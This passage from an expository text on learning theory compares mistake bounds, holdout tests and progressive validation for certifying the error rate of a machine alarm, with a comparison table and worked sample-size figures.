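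Suppose the alarm makes five mistakes in its first 30 days, or 43,200 readings. The measured error rate is about 0.01% and the margin is 0.59 points, so the certified rate is about 0.6%. This holds even if no rule in the class is always right, so progressive validation can still be used when the realizability condition fails or nobody can check it.

The result covers a version chosen at random from the whole run, not the latest version, which is usually the one a vendor wants to ship. It also needs a label for every prediction. If engineers inspect the machine only after alarms, the count leaves out every missed danger. If the inputs aren't i.i.d., the count is still an accurate record of past mistakes, but the formula no longer applies to future predictions.

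### Choosing between them, or using both

Mohri, in *Online Learning Basics*, puts the difference in assumptions in a few words. One theory needs a distribution that stays fixed from training to test, and the other makes no assumption about the distribution and analyses the worst case. The other differences matter just as much to an assessor:

| | Mistake bound | Holdout test |
|---|---|---|
| Object | a learner that keeps updating | a frozen model |
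| Assumptions | some rule in a known class agrees with every label | inputs in use are i.i.d. from the same distribution as the test examples, the model is independent of those examples, and their labels are right |
| Labels needed | one after every prediction, for as long as the system runs | 299 or more, once |
| What it certifies | at most M mistakes in total, with certainty | an error rate of at most ε, with a chosen confidence |
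| How a failure shows | mistake number M + 1 or an empty version space, if the labels arrive | not at all, unless someone labels predictions made in use |

The mistake bound limits the total number of mistakes and the holdout test limits their rate, so which gives the lower figure depends on how long the alarm is used. An error rate of 1% allows an average of 18 mistakes, the same as the mistake bound, in 1,800 readings, or 30 hours of use. The holdout test gives the lower figure over a shorter period, and the mistake bound does over a longer one. To certify an error rate of 18 a year by testing, the engineers would need about 87,500 readings without an error, which would take two months of inspections every minute. To certify the same total over ten years, they would need ten times as many readings.

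A large neural network that stays frozen between releases has no useful mistake bound, so the assessor has to rely on testing. The vendor should repeat the test for every release and whenever the product moves to a new kind of customer or site. For a small, well-understood rule that keeps learning from inspection results that arrive quickly, the mistake bound is better evidence, particularly if the machine's readings drift from one range to another or someone could choose the inputs. If labels arrive quickly but nobody trusts the hypothesis class, progressive validation is the natural choice, although, unlike a mistake bound, it assumes i.i.d. data.

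Neither kind of evidence covers a frozen model whose inputs an adversary can choose. If there are few possible inputs, the engineers can test all of them, which takes 1,023 tests for the alarm. A frozen alarm that passes them all will make no mistakes on any sequence of readings, as long as the correct label for each reading never changes.

An assessor can also use the mistake bound and the holdout test together. An alarm that updates only after mistakes stays the same between them, and it has at most 19 versions in its lifetime. The engineers can set aside 592 labelled readings, keep them away from the learner, and test each version on them as it appears. A version passes if it makes no errors. If the readings are i.i.d., the chance that any of the 19 versions passes despite an error rate above 1% is below 5%. Early versions will often fail, and the engineers can have someone double-check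 the alarm's predictions until a version passes. They shouldn't roll the alarm back, because it would lose what it has learned.

The test results also help engineers interpret later mistakes. A version with an error rate of at most 1% should last 100 readings or more on average before its next mistake. If several versions pass the test and then fail within a few readings, the machine has probably changed since they collected the test set. The engineers would learn this after a handful of mistakes, whereas the mistakes would not exceed the bound until the nineteenth.
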